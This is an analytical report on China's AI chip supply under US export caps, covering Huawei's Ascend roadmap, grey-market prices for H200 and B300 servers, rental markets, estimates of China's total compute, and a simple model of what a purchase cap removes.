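The Chinese government has encouraged companies to use domestic chips since well before the limits on H200 imports. It restricts foreign chips in critical infrastructure and subsidises Chinese chipmakers. According to *China AI Chips*, an overview by the marketing consultancy ChoZan, the industry ministry has also added domestic AI chips to the government procurement list, which makes Huawei's and Cambricon's chips eligible for public purchases. Tom's Hardware reports pressure to meet up to 80% of demand from domestic sources.

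Beijing's preference for using domestic chips for inference suits their capabilities and leaves the limited supply of Nvidia chips for training, where developers lose the most by switching to domestic chips. Investment manager Stephen Wu told AFP that Chinese companies can afford to use more and weaker chips because electricity is cheap and the state subsidises the hardware.

While Huawei sells everything it makes, rules that favor domestic chips mostly decide who gets them. A procurement mandate that gives government offices and state companies priority may even leave private developers with fewer Ascends. Guaranteed demand matters more over several years, because it lets CXMT and SMIC invest without worrying that customers will return to Nvidia. In December 2025, the market research firm TrendForce projected that domestic suppliers would take about half of China's high-end AI chip market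 in 2026. Morgan Stanley forecasts 86% by 2030, according to Wccftech's *Huawei Is The Biggest Winner In China’s AI Market After NVIDIA Pullout*. The domestic share can rise simply because fewer foreign chips enter China.

### How fast the chips are improving

The first version of Huawei's next chip, the Ascend 960, will be ready in the first quarter of 2027, three quarters earlier than planned. Huawei promises twice the performance of the 950 from this version, the 960DT. A second version for FP4 work, the 960PR, is due in the third quarter, according to HardverFokusz.hu's *Huawei* (2026). dpa-AFX's *Huawei Moves Up Ascend 960DT AI Chip Launch To Q1 2027* (2026) gives the old date as the third quarter of 2027, but earlier roadmaps had the fourth. The 970 should follow in 2028 and the 980 in 2029.

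If Huawei keeps to this schedule, it will have a chip with the H200's peak speed almost a year before IFP thought possible. Optimists also point to system design and software. Liao, in *Do Not Underestimate Jensen Huang’s Judgment*, argues that China doesn't need to match Nvidia chip for chip if it can organise many weaker chips into effective systems. Software could also improve quickly. Huawei has opened much of CANN, its counterpart to Nvidia's CUDA, to outside developers, and the 950 supports the programming style that CUDA uses. Epoch AI notes that on identical Nvidia hardware, one inference program produced nearly five times as many tokens as another, so better software alone could improve performance more than a new generation of chips. Cunningham concludes that China is approaching practical self-sufficiency, though with a large loss of efficiency.

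Epoch AI is more sceptical, mainly because Nvidia is improving too. SMIC's next process will fit only about 20% more transistors into the same area, so Huawei has to get most of its planned gains from larger dies or more dies per package, both of which lower yields. In the longer term, Huawei plans to rely on LogicFolding, which stacks logic dies on top of each other. It has begun with phone processors and plans the first Ascend chip of this kind for 2030, two years after Nvidia's first stacked chip is due. Epoch AI therefore expects Huawei's chips to stay three to four years behind Nvidia's through 2030.

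These views conflict less than they seem to, because the optimists are assessing whether Chinese developers can get their work done, while Epoch AI is assessing whether Huawei will catch up with Nvidia. By Epoch AI's figures, Huawei's output with Chinese HBM would grow about eightfold between 2026 and 2028, while Nvidia's would grow about fourfold. Huawei's output would still be 1% of Nvidia's, but a Chinese company trying to replace capped H200s would have far more Ascends available.

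The early arrival of the 960 will improve the speed of each chip more than total supply. A 960 is twice as fast as a 950DT, but its 288 GB of HBM is twice as much as the larger 950DT uses and three times as much as the 96 GB version that Epoch AI expects Huawei to ship in 2026. A fixed supply of HBM would therefore yield a third less computing power if it went into 960s instead of 96 GB 950DTs, unless Huawei also sells a 960 with less memory. Until CXMT's new HBM lines reach full production, developers that get 960s will have better chips, but other customers will probably get fewer.

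## Prices and developers' accounts of shortage

If smuggling, foreign data centres and Huawei together replaced every chip that the limits withhold, a restricted chip would sell in Shenzhen for about its California price plus the smuggler's expenses, because buyers facing a higher price would choose a substitute. A large and lasting premium above that level therefore means that some buyers can't find an equally good substitute for less.

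The premium doesn't measure how many chips are missing. When buyers badly need a chip, a small shortfall can raise its price sharply. The price also rises when smuggling becomes riskier, even if demand hasn't grown.

### H200 servers

By the end of October 2026, an eight-chip H200 server was on offer in mainland China for more than 6 million yuan, about three times its price a year earlier, one person told Reuters in a story carried by CNA. Dealer quotes collected by Shanghai Metals Market (SMM), a Chinese price-reporting company, show the same rise. SMM's *H200 Spot "Cleared by the Hour"* (2026) puts the price at 2.1–2.2 million yuan in the last quarter of 2025, 4.8–5 million in the second quarter of 2026 and up to 5.78 million in mid-September. A week later, Shenzhen dealers were asking 6 million, according to SMM's *Indexes Edge Up for Two Cards; H200 Rental at 98,000*.

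The closest comparison is with Hong Kong, where dealers the same week asked $693,000 to $750,000 per server for large lots that could not go to the mainland. At November's rate of about 6.7 yuan to the dollar, the Shenzhen price was $896,000, which is 19% to 29% higher than in Hong Kong. Some mainland quotes include China's 13% value-added tax. If the Shenzhen price did, it was only 6% to 14% higher before tax.

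But the Hong Kong price was itself high. Eight H200s at the licensed price of $27,000 cost $216,000. Even if the rest of the server cost another $216,000, the total would be $432,000, and the lowest Hong Kong quote was 60% above that. Dealers could hardly have asked so much if the 600,000 H200s reportedly stored in the city had been on open sale, so they probably had no access to most of that stock.

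Some of the increase is worldwide. Nvidia told investors in November that customers renewing multi-year leases on Hopper chips were paying up to twice the original price, the Chinese technology site IT之家 reported in *英伟达披露 GPU 租赁价格上涨*. H200 servers in China cost about 2.8 times as much as in late 2025. Rents and purchase prices may not move together, but the worldwide rise could plausibly explain more than half of the increase in China.

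Higher prices for ordinary memory explain little of the increase in the server's price. A server with two terabytes of memory needs 32 modules of 64 GB, which together cost 410,000 to 560,000 yuan in September. Even if that entire cost had been added over the previous year, it would account for at most a seventh of the increase.

### Blackwell servers

The premium on the B300 has grown from almost nothing to several times the price abroad. The table combines figures from The Standard's *Prices of Nvidia's B300 server at US$1 million in China* (2026), a Reuters story; two Tom's Hardware articles on Financial Times reports, *China black market Nvidia prices rocket in wake of smuggling crackdown* and *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China*; and Freedom Bunker's *Nvidia B300 Servers Hit $3 Million In China's Grey Market* (2026), a repost of a summary of South China Morning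 Post reporting. The ratios use 7 yuan to the dollar up to June and 6.7 after that.

| Date | Eight-chip B300 server in China | Price abroad | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late 2025 | about 4 million yuan | $500,000 | 1.1 |
| April 2026 | about 7 million yuan | $550,000 | 1.8 |
| June 2026 | over 8 million yuan | $550,000 (April price) | over 2 |
| October 2026 | 18.5 million yuan | $600,000 | 4.6 |
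| Late November 2026 | about 22 million yuan | $550,000–1.2 million | 2.7–6.0 |

The last ratio spans a wide range because reports disagree about the American price. Hindustan Times' *Nvidia's restricted AI servers advertised for $3 million in China* gives $550,000, while Freedom Bunker cites US listings of $770,000 to $1.2 million. Ferreira (2026), in *Export-banned Nvidia Blackwell B300 servers are openly for sale in China*, reports offers of up to $3.4 million and a markup of five to six times, which fits the lower American price. Over the year, the Chinese price rose by a factor of 5.5 and the American price by a factor of 1.1 to 2.4, so the Chinese price at least doubled relative to the American one.

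In late 2025 the premium on smuggled chips was small enough that smuggling nearly replaced what the controls withheld, at least for buyers willing to deal with smugglers. Dealers had charged much more earlier that year. In early 2025 they asked $600,000 for a server whose eight Blackwell chips cost $240,000 to $320,000 through official channels, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese firms get Blackwell chips by ordering through nearby countries*. By mid-2025 they charged about 50% more than US prices for B200 racks (Notebookcheck's *Billion-dollar Nvidia B200 shipments bypass US export curbs to China*).

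The timing of the later price rise suggests that enforcement caused much of it. Reuters' sources linked the jump in early 2026 to the March prosecution of Supermicro's co-founder, and investigations in Taiwan and Malaysia followed. The November rule on remote access can't explain most of the increase, because Blackwell servers already cost more than 20 million yuan at the end of October. Dealers may have anticipated the rule, though, since SMM reported in September that BIS was drafting one.

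Buyers have also bid up the prices of much older chips. The price of a server with A100s, which Nvidia launched in 2020, rose from about 200,000 yuan in late 2025 to as much as 600,000 by June. In September SMM recorded prices of 1.15 to 1.35 million yuan for complete A100 servers, though these had the 80 GB version of the chip and the June figure may be for a lower-spec version. A Shenzhen reseller told the South China Morning Post that B300 servers had "long been out of stock", which left buyers with the H200, H100 and A100.

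### Are the offers real?

Most of these figures are asking prices. Hindustan Times reports that influencers on Douyin, the Chinese version of TikTok, advertise B300 servers, and that people in the trade warned the New York Post that many sellers could be middlemen or scammers. SMM's chief analyst for computing power says that actual transaction prices are opaque and that sellers quote prices on different bases (Yicai Global, *Shanghai Metals Market Launches Computing Power Rental Price Index*, 2026).

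The evidence for the H200 is better. On 21 October Northwestern Polytechnical University, in Xi'an, named a supplier for two H200 cards at 437,350 yuan each, according to EconoTimes' *Hong Kong H200 Inventory Awaits Shipment* (2026). The notice doesn't confirm delivery, but the price is within 3% of what dealers had quoted SMM a month earlier. At about $65,000 per card, it is more than double the $30,000 average that C4ADS found in Chinese procurement contracts up to January 2026. The cards are the plug-in version, which is cheaper than the version in the 6-million-yuan servers.

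The B300's price is harder to confirm. A lender made a $14 million loan against a GB300 rack in Shanghai, or $194,000 per chip, so at least one lender accepted a high value, although it may also have relied on the borrower's other assets. Rents abroad are a reason to doubt the price. At the late-November rate of $7.19 per chip-hour, the Chinese price of 22 million yuan would rent an eight-chip server continuously for six and a half years. A buyer abroad who pays $600,000 for a server spends as much as 14 months' rent. Few companies would equip a large cluster at the Chinese price, and a small number of urgent purchases could be keeping it high.

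### Rents inside and outside China

In 2024 Chinese data centres charged about $6 an hour for a server with eight restricted A100 chips, against $10 in the United States (GZERO Media's *When banned US chips are cheaper in China*). By June 2026 a Financial Times survey found that Chinese rental prices matched or exceeded American ones.

The table shows rents in China for eight-chip servers. The A100 and H100 figures are SMM's quotes from September. The H200 figure comes from a lease of 128 servers that SMM reported as confirmed in October, and the B300 figure is the highest rent Reuters heard of in April.

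| Chip | Yuan per server per month | Dollars per chip-hour |
|---|---|---|
| A100 | 37,500 | 0.97 |
| H100 | 82,500 | 2.14 |
| H200 | 127,000 | 3.29 |
| B300 | 190,000 | 4.71 |

Outside China, the B300 rented for $4.55 per chip-hour in November 2025 and $7.72 by the end of October 2026, according to The Business Times' *Asia data centres sound out US clients to replace China demand*. Rent in China in April was therefore probably no higher than rent abroad, although a B300 server already cost 1.8 times as much to buy in China.

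That difference could arise because the owners leasing out servers bought them earlier, at lower prices. A five-year H200 lease at 120,000 yuan a month brings in 7.2 million yuan, only 1.2 million more than the server now costs. The owner has to cover financing and upkeep from that 1.2 million, so hardly anyone would buy H200s at today's price to rent them out on those terms. Rents should rise as old leases expire.

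Rents for AI chips rose in China and fell abroad after BIS restricted remote access. One reseller said B300 rents in China had risen nearly 10% from mid-November. Liquid Compute, an American start-up that tracks the market, recorded a 7% fall abroad, to $7.19. Its chief executive said that data centres in Asia were trying to find American customers for capacity meant for Chinese ones. Freedom Bunker, citing Goldman Sachs notes, reports that multi-year rents for some advanced chips fell 30% to 40% within weeks, mainly in Southeast Asia. This is good evidence that renting abroad had been a real substitute, and that other sources didn't immediately replace it.

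The size of the effect is uncertain. Rents abroad had already begun to fall in October, before the rule. EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) reports another index, in which the B300 rented for $10.85 in late November, about 50% above Liquid Compute's figure, and B200 rents were rising.

### The price of Chinese chips

Chinese-made chips have become more expensive too. Between early 2026 and September, Huawei's Ascend 910C went from 90,000 to more than 110,000 yuan and the 950PR from 60,000 to more than 80,000, according to TechCentral.ie's *Prices of Chinese AI chips soar due to shortage of HBM memory*. Huawei raised the price of the 950DT by 20% to 50% in two months, to over 250,000 yuan.

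Per unit of peak speed, the 950DT costs about as much as an H200 on the unofficial market. It provides roughly 0.5 H100e, so a buyer pays about 500,000 yuan per H100e, compared with 437,350 for the university's H200 cards. The 910C costs under 140,000 yuan per H100e based on its FP16 speed, but about 275,000 based on its FP8 speed. H200 prices could not have risen so far above the 910C's if the 910C were a close substitute and freely available.

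### How the large platforms cope

Most public evidence on what Chinese developers lack comes from unnamed people speaking to newspapers. The companies' actions are more informative because they cost the companies money.

The large platforms have money but can't always buy the chips they want. Tom's Hardware, citing the Financial Times, reports that Tencent has agreed to lease 100,000 Nvidia chips from Oracle in Southeast Asia, and that ByteDance and Alibaba have sought similar long-term leases. Chinese companies have also bought more than a million Nvidia gaming and workstation cards this year. Their orders for the RTX Pro 5500 have passed six million, twice what Nvidia could reportedly make in 2027. Some buyers probably ordered more than they need because they expect Nvidia to ration deliveries.

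The leases are at risk. Before the November rule, Nvidia told its cloud partners orally that at least 51% of their services must go to non-Chinese customers. The requirement applies only to new contracts, but some data centres may cut back if they can't find enough other tenants. Tencent, Alibaba and ByteDance have begun moving their 2027 hardware budgets to Chinese chips, according to *美封殺AI算力 輝達伺服器傳中國黑市炒至300萬美元* (方, 2026). ByteDance also has some priority in getting Chinese chips. The chipmaker Iluvatar CoreX doubled its deliveries to the company to 100,000 chips this year and diverted chips it had meant to use itself.

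Smuggled servers are a poor solution for companies of this size. Many avoid holding Nvidia hardware on their own books for fear of American sanctions, Reuters reported. One leading cloud company, which SMM doesn't name, now asks for a customs declaration and proof of ownership before it rents a server (SMM's *H20 Beijing-Tianjin-Hebei Lower Bound Loosens, Inference Resources Expand via Direct Contracts*). Any platform that requires these documents loses access to much of the unofficial supply.

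Tencent meets its own computing needs before those of its cloud customers, so the shortage may look smaller in its products than it is for the start-ups that rent computing power from it.

### How start-ups cope

Moonshot has held talks about renting clusters of at least 8,000 Blackwells in Europe to serve its users. Eight thousand Blackwells are equivalent to about 18,000 H100e, which is a quarter of a full H200 allotment and at least 24 times the new threshold for remote access. One source told CNBC of a proposal that Moonshot pay 30% to 50% more upfront than a non-Chinese customer would. MiniMax, another language model developer, rents chips both in China and abroad.

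Smaller buyers often can't get chips even at the going price. In mid-September about 58% of the H200 offers SMM recorded were for 32 servers or more, while about 60% of inquiries were for fewer than ten, and sellers saw little reason to split their lots. Used servers cost only 6.3% less than new ones. In the rental market, a customer offering 100,000 yuan a month for H100 servers, 18% above the top of the usual range, couldn't find any (SMM's *H100 long-term contract at 87,000, 910C first quoted at 66,000*).

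One technology company wanted 16 H200 servers to train a model with 300 billion parameters, according to SMM's *H200 Cluster Demand Emerges, Whole-machine Warranty Premium*. The servers would cost about $14 million at 6 million yuan each. Under the assumptions used earlier for 75,000 H200s, their 128 chips would provide about 3.4 × 10²³ operations in 90 days, a sixtieth of the computation used to train GPT-4.

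### Other explanations

Companies have reasons to exaggerate a shortage. Developers want licences from Washington and import permits from Beijing, and dealers profit from talk of scarcity. Nvidia has reason to play the shortage down, and has called smuggling "a drop in the bucket" beside the "ocean of domestic compute" China already has (Tom's Hardware). Buyers wouldn't pay several times the American price for a B300 if Chinese chips could do the same work, though Nvidia may be right about the quantities.

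Strong growth in demand is a better explanation for part of the rise. Morgan Stanley found that Chinese models' share of the world's token use rose from 5% to 32% in the year to March 2026, and that MiniMax, Zhipu and Alibaba's Qwen each reported usage up as much as six- or sevenfold since December. Companies that grew this fast had found a lot of computing power, though the worldwide share may overstate how much, because developers outside China can run openly published Chinese models on their own chips. But demand has also grown outside China, where B300 servers have not become five times as expensive.

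The existence of good Chinese models also doesn't show how far the caps limit access to chips. Developers may have built them with efficient methods, or with rented or smuggled Blackwells, as DePue's analysis of the models' parameters suggests. Greater efficiency doesn't necessarily reduce the need for chips. Colette Kress told Nvidia's investors that the price of AI tokens had fallen by nearly 60% since May, and that cheaper tokens had increased demand for computing power.

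## Estimates of total compute and of what a cap removes

High prices show that Chinese buyers are short of chips, but not by how much. Measuring the shortage requires estimating how much computing power Chinese developers already have and how much they would add without the limits. Published estimates of the total at the end of 2025 range from about one million to 2.8 million H100e, mostly because analysts include different things.

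### Adding up the supply

In April 2026 ChinaTalk published two estimates by different analysts, who compared results only after both had finished. Aqib Zakaria added up every source of chips.

| Source | H100e | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| Legal imports from Nvidia and AMD | 463,000 | 395,000 to 570,000 |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 194,000 to 1.3 million |
| Chinese-made chips | 904,000 | 560,000 to 1.1 million |
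| Chips rented abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000 to 1.8 million |
| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8 to 4.8 million |

The figure for legal imports is the most reliable part of the estimate, because Nvidia and AMD publish accounts. Nearly half of the legally imported chips' computing speed came from 1.5 million H20s, and another quarter came from H800s. The count leaves out the H200, which had not yet reached China, and Zakaria did not subtract chips that have failed in use.

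The range for the total runs almost exactly from the sum of the four low ends to the sum of the four high ends, which would be right only if all four estimates were wrong in the same direction. If the errors are independent, the range narrows to roughly 2.2 to 4 million. Errors in different rows may also partly cancel, because a chip that left Megaspeed's books could be in China or in a rented data centre, but not in both.

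More than a third of the total is rented. Zakaria doubted that Chinese companies could use the rented chips for large training runs, because of the long-distance network delay. A reader replied, probably rightly, that this delay hardly matters for training. During training the chips exchange data mainly with each other inside the data centre, and the developer in China only has to start the run and collect the results. Chinese rules on sending user data abroad may be the larger obstacle.

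### Working back from the workload

Nick Corvino, also writing for ChinaTalk, estimated how much computing power China's AI services and laboratories need, and then how many chips that implies:

- Running models for consumers, companies, recommendation systems and the government takes 237,000 H100e working around the clock.
- Operators keep spare capacity for busy hours, so he assumes that inference chips work 55% of the time: 237,000 ÷ 0.55 = 431,000 H100e.
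- Training takes 298 million H100e-hours a year. A training chip works four months a year at 80%, or 2,336 hours, which implies 128,000 H100e.
- Together that makes about 558,000 H100e, the smallest fleet that could do the work.
- He assumes that only 20% of all the chips China has bought are in use, since others are in transit, awaiting installation or in reserve: 558,000 ÷ 0.20 = 2.8 million H100e.

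The inputs vary in quality. The biggest item in inference is companies' use of models through paid interfaces. Corvino set this at about 40% of his estimate for the United States, or 50,000 H100e. He allowed 45,000 H100e for surveillance, military and industrial systems and called it the number he trusted least. The 300 million occasional AI users need about 1,000 H100e in total.

The two utilisation rates matter far more than any of these items. Corvino based both on conversations and the range other analysts use. The table shows his total recalculated at both ends of each range.

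| Inference chips at work | 10% of fleet in use | 20% of fleet in use | 30% of fleet in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% of the time | 7.2 million | 3.6 million | 2.4 million |
| 55% of the time | 5.6 million | 2.8 million | 1.9 million |
| 70% of the time | 4.7 million | 2.3 million | 1.6 million |

The last step may also count idle chips twice. Corvino defines the 20% as the share of all chips in use at a given moment, but the 558,000 he divides by it already includes inference chips waiting for requests and training chips between runs. Only about 271,000 H100e are in use at any moment, 237,000 for inference and an average of 34,000 for training. Dividing 271,000 by 20% gives 1.4 million, half his result of 2.8 million. His result would require 90% of China's chips to be idle at any time, which is hard to reconcile with the price of H200 servers tripling within a year. Some of the idle chips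 may be old models or belong to owners who don't rent them out, but probably not most.

Corvino's training estimate looks low. At 35% of peak speed, 298 million H100e-hours come to about 3.7 × 10²⁶ operations, which would put all of China's training for a year, including failed experiments, below the usual estimate for Grok 4 alone. He based the figure on DeepSeek's V3, which took unusually little compute to train, and raised it by half because he thinks Chinese laboratories understate their computing power.

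Another reader challenged ChinaTalk from the opposite side. China's State Council Information Office had claimed that the country processes 140 trillion tokens a day, and the reader calculated that this would take 7.3 million H100e. That figure implies that each H100e produces 0.8 million tokens an hour, the rate Corvino used for American companies. Cunningham estimates that Huawei chips running DeepSeek's V4 produce tokens many times faster. At those speeds, 140 trillion tokens a day would need only 130,000 to 750,000 Huawei chips, so the official count is compatible with almost any total under discussion.

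The estimate ranges from 1.4 to 7 million depending on assumptions that nobody has measured. Its match with Zakaria's count therefore adds little confidence, and the supply count is the better guide.

### What the other totals include

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimates that Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, or a little over one million of 20 million H100 equivalents. Google alone owned about five million. The estimate covers chips that mainland customers bought from Nvidia, AMD and Huawei, and leaves out smuggled chips, rented chips and chips from smaller Chinese makers. The same categories in ChinaTalk's count total 1.16 million, but those figures come largely from Epoch AI's data, so they are not an independent check.

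A later Epoch AI dataset tracks chips through customs records instead of company accounts. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that about 10% of the AI computing power produced since 2022 ended up in China, including what China made itself, and 72% in the United States. Customs data can reveal some chips that ownership estimates miss. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded $0.6 billion of exports to China. Epoch AI considers this gap consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggling.

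A ChinaTalk reader pointed to a speech on the website of China's National Data Administration that put the country's AI computing power at 1.59 million petaflops at the end of 2025. (A petaflop is 10¹⁵ operations per second.) If the figure refers to FP16 speed, it equals 1.6 million H100e. If it refers to FP8, it equals half that.

| Estimate | Legal imports | Smuggled | Huawei | Other Chinese makers | Rented abroad | H100e |
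|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChinaTalk, supply | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | 2.8 million |
| ChinaTalk, workload | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | 2.8 million |
| Epoch AI, ownership | yes | no | yes | no | no | just over 1 million |
| Epoch AI, ownership plus its smuggling estimate | yes | yes | yes | no | no | about 1.7 million |
| Epoch AI, customs records | yes | in part | yes | yes | no | about 10% of the world total |
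| National Data Administration | yes | unknown | yes | yes | no | 1.6 million if FP16 |

The estimates differ less than their headline figures do. ChinaTalk's supply count is 1.8 million without the rented chips, and 10% of 20 million would be two million, although the customs data may cover a longer period. Chips physically in China at the end of 2025 therefore probably totaled 1.6 to 2 million H100e, and renting added roughly 0.7 to 1 million.

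A rough estimate for the end of 2026 starts from 1.8 to 2 million H100e in China and adds 880,000 H100e from Huawei, 50,000 to 100,000 imported H200s, and 100,000 to 480,000 H100e of smuggled chips. The upper smuggling figure is Epoch AI's estimate for 2025, and the lower assumes that enforcement cut smuggling by about four fifths. The total is 2.8 to 3.5 million H100e, or roughly 8% to 9% of the world total if American production in 2026 matched the Institute for Progress (IFP) forecast. China's stock would have grown by more than half in a year, while its share of the world total would have hardly changed.

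### Grunewald's forecast for 2026

The researcher Erich Grunewald forecast that China would acquire about 320,000 B300e in 2026, with a 90% range of 150,000 to 600,000. He expected licensed H200s to supply about 60% of that total and Huawei chips made in China about 25%. He expected the rest to be smuggled chips and Ascends whose dies Chinese companies had ordered illegally from foreign factories. He left out rented chips because their users don't own them.

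He calculated that the total would have been enough to train about six models the size of Grok 4 at once. It was only slightly more than the 300,000 B300e he expected at one American site, the campus Oracle is building for OpenAI in Abilene, Texas.

The table compares his median with the year's evidence, at 0.44 B300e per H200 and the same ratio for H100e.

| Source | Forecast (B300e) | Evidence so far (B300e) |
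|---|---|---|
| Licensed H200s | 192,000 | 22,000 to 44,000 |
| Huawei chips made in China | 80,000 | 387,000 |
| Smuggled chips and Ascends made abroad | 48,000 | no estimate for 2026, but 211,000 smuggled in 2025 |
| Total | 320,000 | about 460,000 to 640,000 |

The low total assumes that he was right about smuggling, and the high total assumes that smuggling continued at the 2025 rate. Most of the span between them lies inside his range, but the order of the sources by size has reversed. He expected the equivalent of 436,000 licensed H200s, and perhaps 50,000 to 100,000 reached the mainland. The 600,000 reportedly stored in Hong Kong would have more than met his forecast, so he wasn't far wrong about how many chips Nvidia would make available, but he didn't foresee that Beijing would refuse to let them in.

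The Huawei figure was too low for a different reason. Grunewald correctly expected a shortage of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) to limit Ascend production. By Epoch AI's estimate, Ascends that used newly made Chinese memory or memory smuggled during the year total about 71,000 B300e, close to his 80,000. The other 300,000 or so B300e are from Ascends that used old memory stock or needed no HBM.

### The American lead with and without exports

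The lead of 21 to 49 times in newly made computing power that IFP calculated for the United States in 2026 assumed no exports and no smuggling. The same report modelled nine scenarios in which Chinese companies could buy H200s without a limit on quantity. The American lead fell to between 1.3 and 4 times, or to between 2.1 and 6.7 times if American developers could make full use of Blackwell's FP4 speed. (The report's own summary gives 1.2 as the lowest figure.)

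These results depend on IFP's assumptions that Chinese companies would also smuggle some Blackwells, that the Chinese government would subsidise purchases by up to $15 billion, and that H200 orders would take some factory capacity away from chips for American buyers. On IFP's figures, the H200 delivers 70% as much FP8 speed per dollar as the B300, so a Chinese company could build a training cluster as powerful as an American one for about 50% more money. If money can make up for slower chips, a limit on speed does little by itself, and the limit on quantity accounts for most of the restriction on Chinese developers.

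Nobody adopted unlimited exports, so the scenarios are an outer bound. The year's records allow a calculation closer to what happened, which divides IFP's later estimate of American production in 2026, 6.89 million B300e, by Chinese supply under four assumptions about imports. The middle column uses Epoch AI's estimate of Huawei's output, and the last uses the top of IFP's range, 160,000 B300e.

| Imports added to Huawei's output | American lead (Epoch AI's Huawei estimate) | American lead (IFP's Huawei estimate) |
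|---|---|---|
| None | 18 times | 43 times |
| H200s that reached the mainland | 16 to 17 times | 34 to 38 times |
| All 880,000 chips licensed by May | 9 times | 13 times |
| All 3.4 million chips requested | 3.7 times | 4.2 times |

The calculation treats every chip as an H200 and leaves out smuggling, renting and any loss of American supply. Even so, the last row is near the top of IFP's FP8 range, which suggests that "unrestricted" exports would have been much like granting every application. IFP's lowest ratios are less plausible because they would require several million more H200s, and Nvidia had sold about two million worldwide by the end of 2025.

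The chips BIS had licensed by May have the same total computing speed as Huawei's whole output for the year, about 880,000 H100e each. Delivering all of the licensed chips would have doubled what China gained from these two sources and halved the American lead, but the chips Beijing let in barely changed that lead.

### Whether imports displace Huawei's chips

These ratios assume that an imported chip adds to Chinese supply. Jensen Huang argued against this for years. Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026) reports that in April 2026 he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that conceding the Chinese market would be "a disservice to our country". According to Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026), he argued that shutting out American chipmakers helps their Chinese competitors. Jeffrey Kessler of BIS defended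 the January rule in similar terms, saying that controlled sales would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem".

The argument that H200 sales slow Huawei is that a company that buys an H200 doesn't buy an Ascend, so Huawei earns less, fewer developers write software for its chips, and its next generation arrives later or works less well. Each step can fail, since buyers must have a real choice between the two chips, Beijing must let them make it, and Huawei's investment must depend on its sales.

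IFP disputes that Nvidia's sales in China displace Huawei's. It argues that Chinese factories can't make enough processor dies and memory to meet demand, so Huawei sells everything it makes whether or not Nvidia is in the market, and each H200 sold there adds to China's total supply. IFP also expects Beijing to keep up demand for Huawei's Ascend chips through procurement rules and to keep subsidising chipmakers, whatever Washington does.

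Huawei's position in 2026 fits IFP's account. Demand exceeded its output and its prices were rising, so an extra H200 would hardly have reduced its sales. The only possible exception is the 950PR, which Huawei could make in larger numbers if it had the customers, because the chip needs no HBM. Its price rose by about a third during the year, which suggests that it was scarce too.

Beijing's actions fit Huang's account better. Chinese customs officers received orders to block the H200 in the same month that Washington relaxed its policy, according to the newsletter AI Central, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick confirmed in April that Nvidia had earned nothing from H200 sales in China. Beijing would have had less reason to block the chips if it thought imports would not hurt Huawei and other Chinese chipmakers, though it may also have feared relying on a supplier that Washington could cut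 off.

But the import permits also prevent Huang's proposed remedy from working. Nvidia can't take customers from Huawei if the Chinese government decides who may buy Nvidia's chips. The few H200s it admitted were meant for training, where Ascends are weakest, so they were the least likely to replace Ascends. IFP correctly predicted that each chip would add to the total, but it overestimated how many there would be. It had expected large purchases partly because China had placed no restrictions on the H200, but China imposed them within weeks.

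Market shares are poor evidence in this dispute because Chinese suppliers' shares rise whenever imports fall. Epoch AI found that Huawei overtook Nvidia as China's main source of new computing power in 2025 largely because H20 exports had stopped. Tom's Hardware reported that Nvidia's share of the Chinese market had dropped below 60% before H200 sales began, with Chinese makers delivering 1.65 million AI chips. TrendForce's *China's Aggressive Push for High-End AI Chip Autonomy* (2026) forecast that Chinese suppliers would take nearly 90% of the high-end market in 2026, up from about half in the firm's December 2025 projection.

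A subtler version of Huang's argument concerns software. IFP concedes in a footnote that a complete ban could lead Beijing to send Ascends to expert developers such as DeepSeek, who would improve Huawei's software faster than government offices would. IFP replies that Chinese developers will support Huawei anyway, voluntarily or under pressure, and that better software is of little use without more chips. The concern deserves more weight than IFP gave it, because in 2026 Meituan trained a large model on Chinese chips, DeepSeek ordered 160,000 Ascends, and the biggest platforms began moving their 2027 budgets to Chinese suppliers. The shortage of Nvidia chips probably hastened all three, though nobody has measured by how much.

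If the United States had delivered all 880,000 licensed chips, the sale would have had to reduce later Chinese production by 880,000 H100e to leave China with no more computing power in the long run. Epoch AI expects Huawei to make about one million H100e a year with Chinese memory by 2028, so that reduction would equal nearly a full year of Huawei's production at that level. A reduction that large seems unlikely while memory limits output and the state pays for much of the investment.

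Huang has also claimed that China already has enough computing power. According to ChinaTalk's *No Jensen, Not All Compute is Created Equal*, he called AI "a parallel computing problem" in the same podcast and asked why Chinese companies couldn't just use several times as many chips. ChinaTalk replied that a single total hides large differences between chips. Corvino likewise argues that training needs a company's best chips, so a country can have plenty of inference capacity and still be slow to train its next model. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent have tried to buy and lease hundreds of thousands of Nvidia chips, which they would not have done if the total were sufficient.

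### A simple model of a cap

Two formulas separate the quantities that the debate tends to run together:

Removed by a cap = (chips obtainable without the cap − cap) × (1 − share replaced)

Added by a sale = chips sold × (1 − share displaced)

The first formula applies only to a binding cap. The share replaced should include only chips that the buyer gets because of the cap. Tencent's lease of 15,000 Blackwells in Japan, for instance, predates the reported limit of 75,000 chips per customer, so it doesn't replace chips the limit withheld.

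A cap of 75,000 H200s withholds 75,000 from a company that could otherwise obtain 150,000, the number Alibaba and ByteDance said they wanted. The table's figures for the share of that loss the company replaces from other sources are assumptions. Before November 2026, a rich company could rent Blackwells at world prices, so the middle case is 60%. After the rule on remote access, the middle case is 25%, because the company depends on sold-out Ascends, smuggled servers it would prefer not to own, gaming and workstation cards, and whatever rentals BIS licenses.

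| Case | Share replaced | Net loss (H200s) | Loss as share of 150,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the rule, low substitution | 30% | 52,500 | 35% |
| Before the rule, middle | 60% | 30,000 | 20% |
| Before the rule, high | 90% | 7,500 | 5% |
| After the rule, low substitution | 10% | 67,500 | 45% |
| After the rule, middle | 25% | 56,250 | 38% |
| After the rule, high | 50% | 37,500 | 25% |

In the middle case, the remote-access rule nearly doubles the effect of the purchase cap. The same numbers apply to a cap that counts Nvidia and AMD chips together, because it would also have withheld 75,000 licensed chips each from ByteDance and Tencent.

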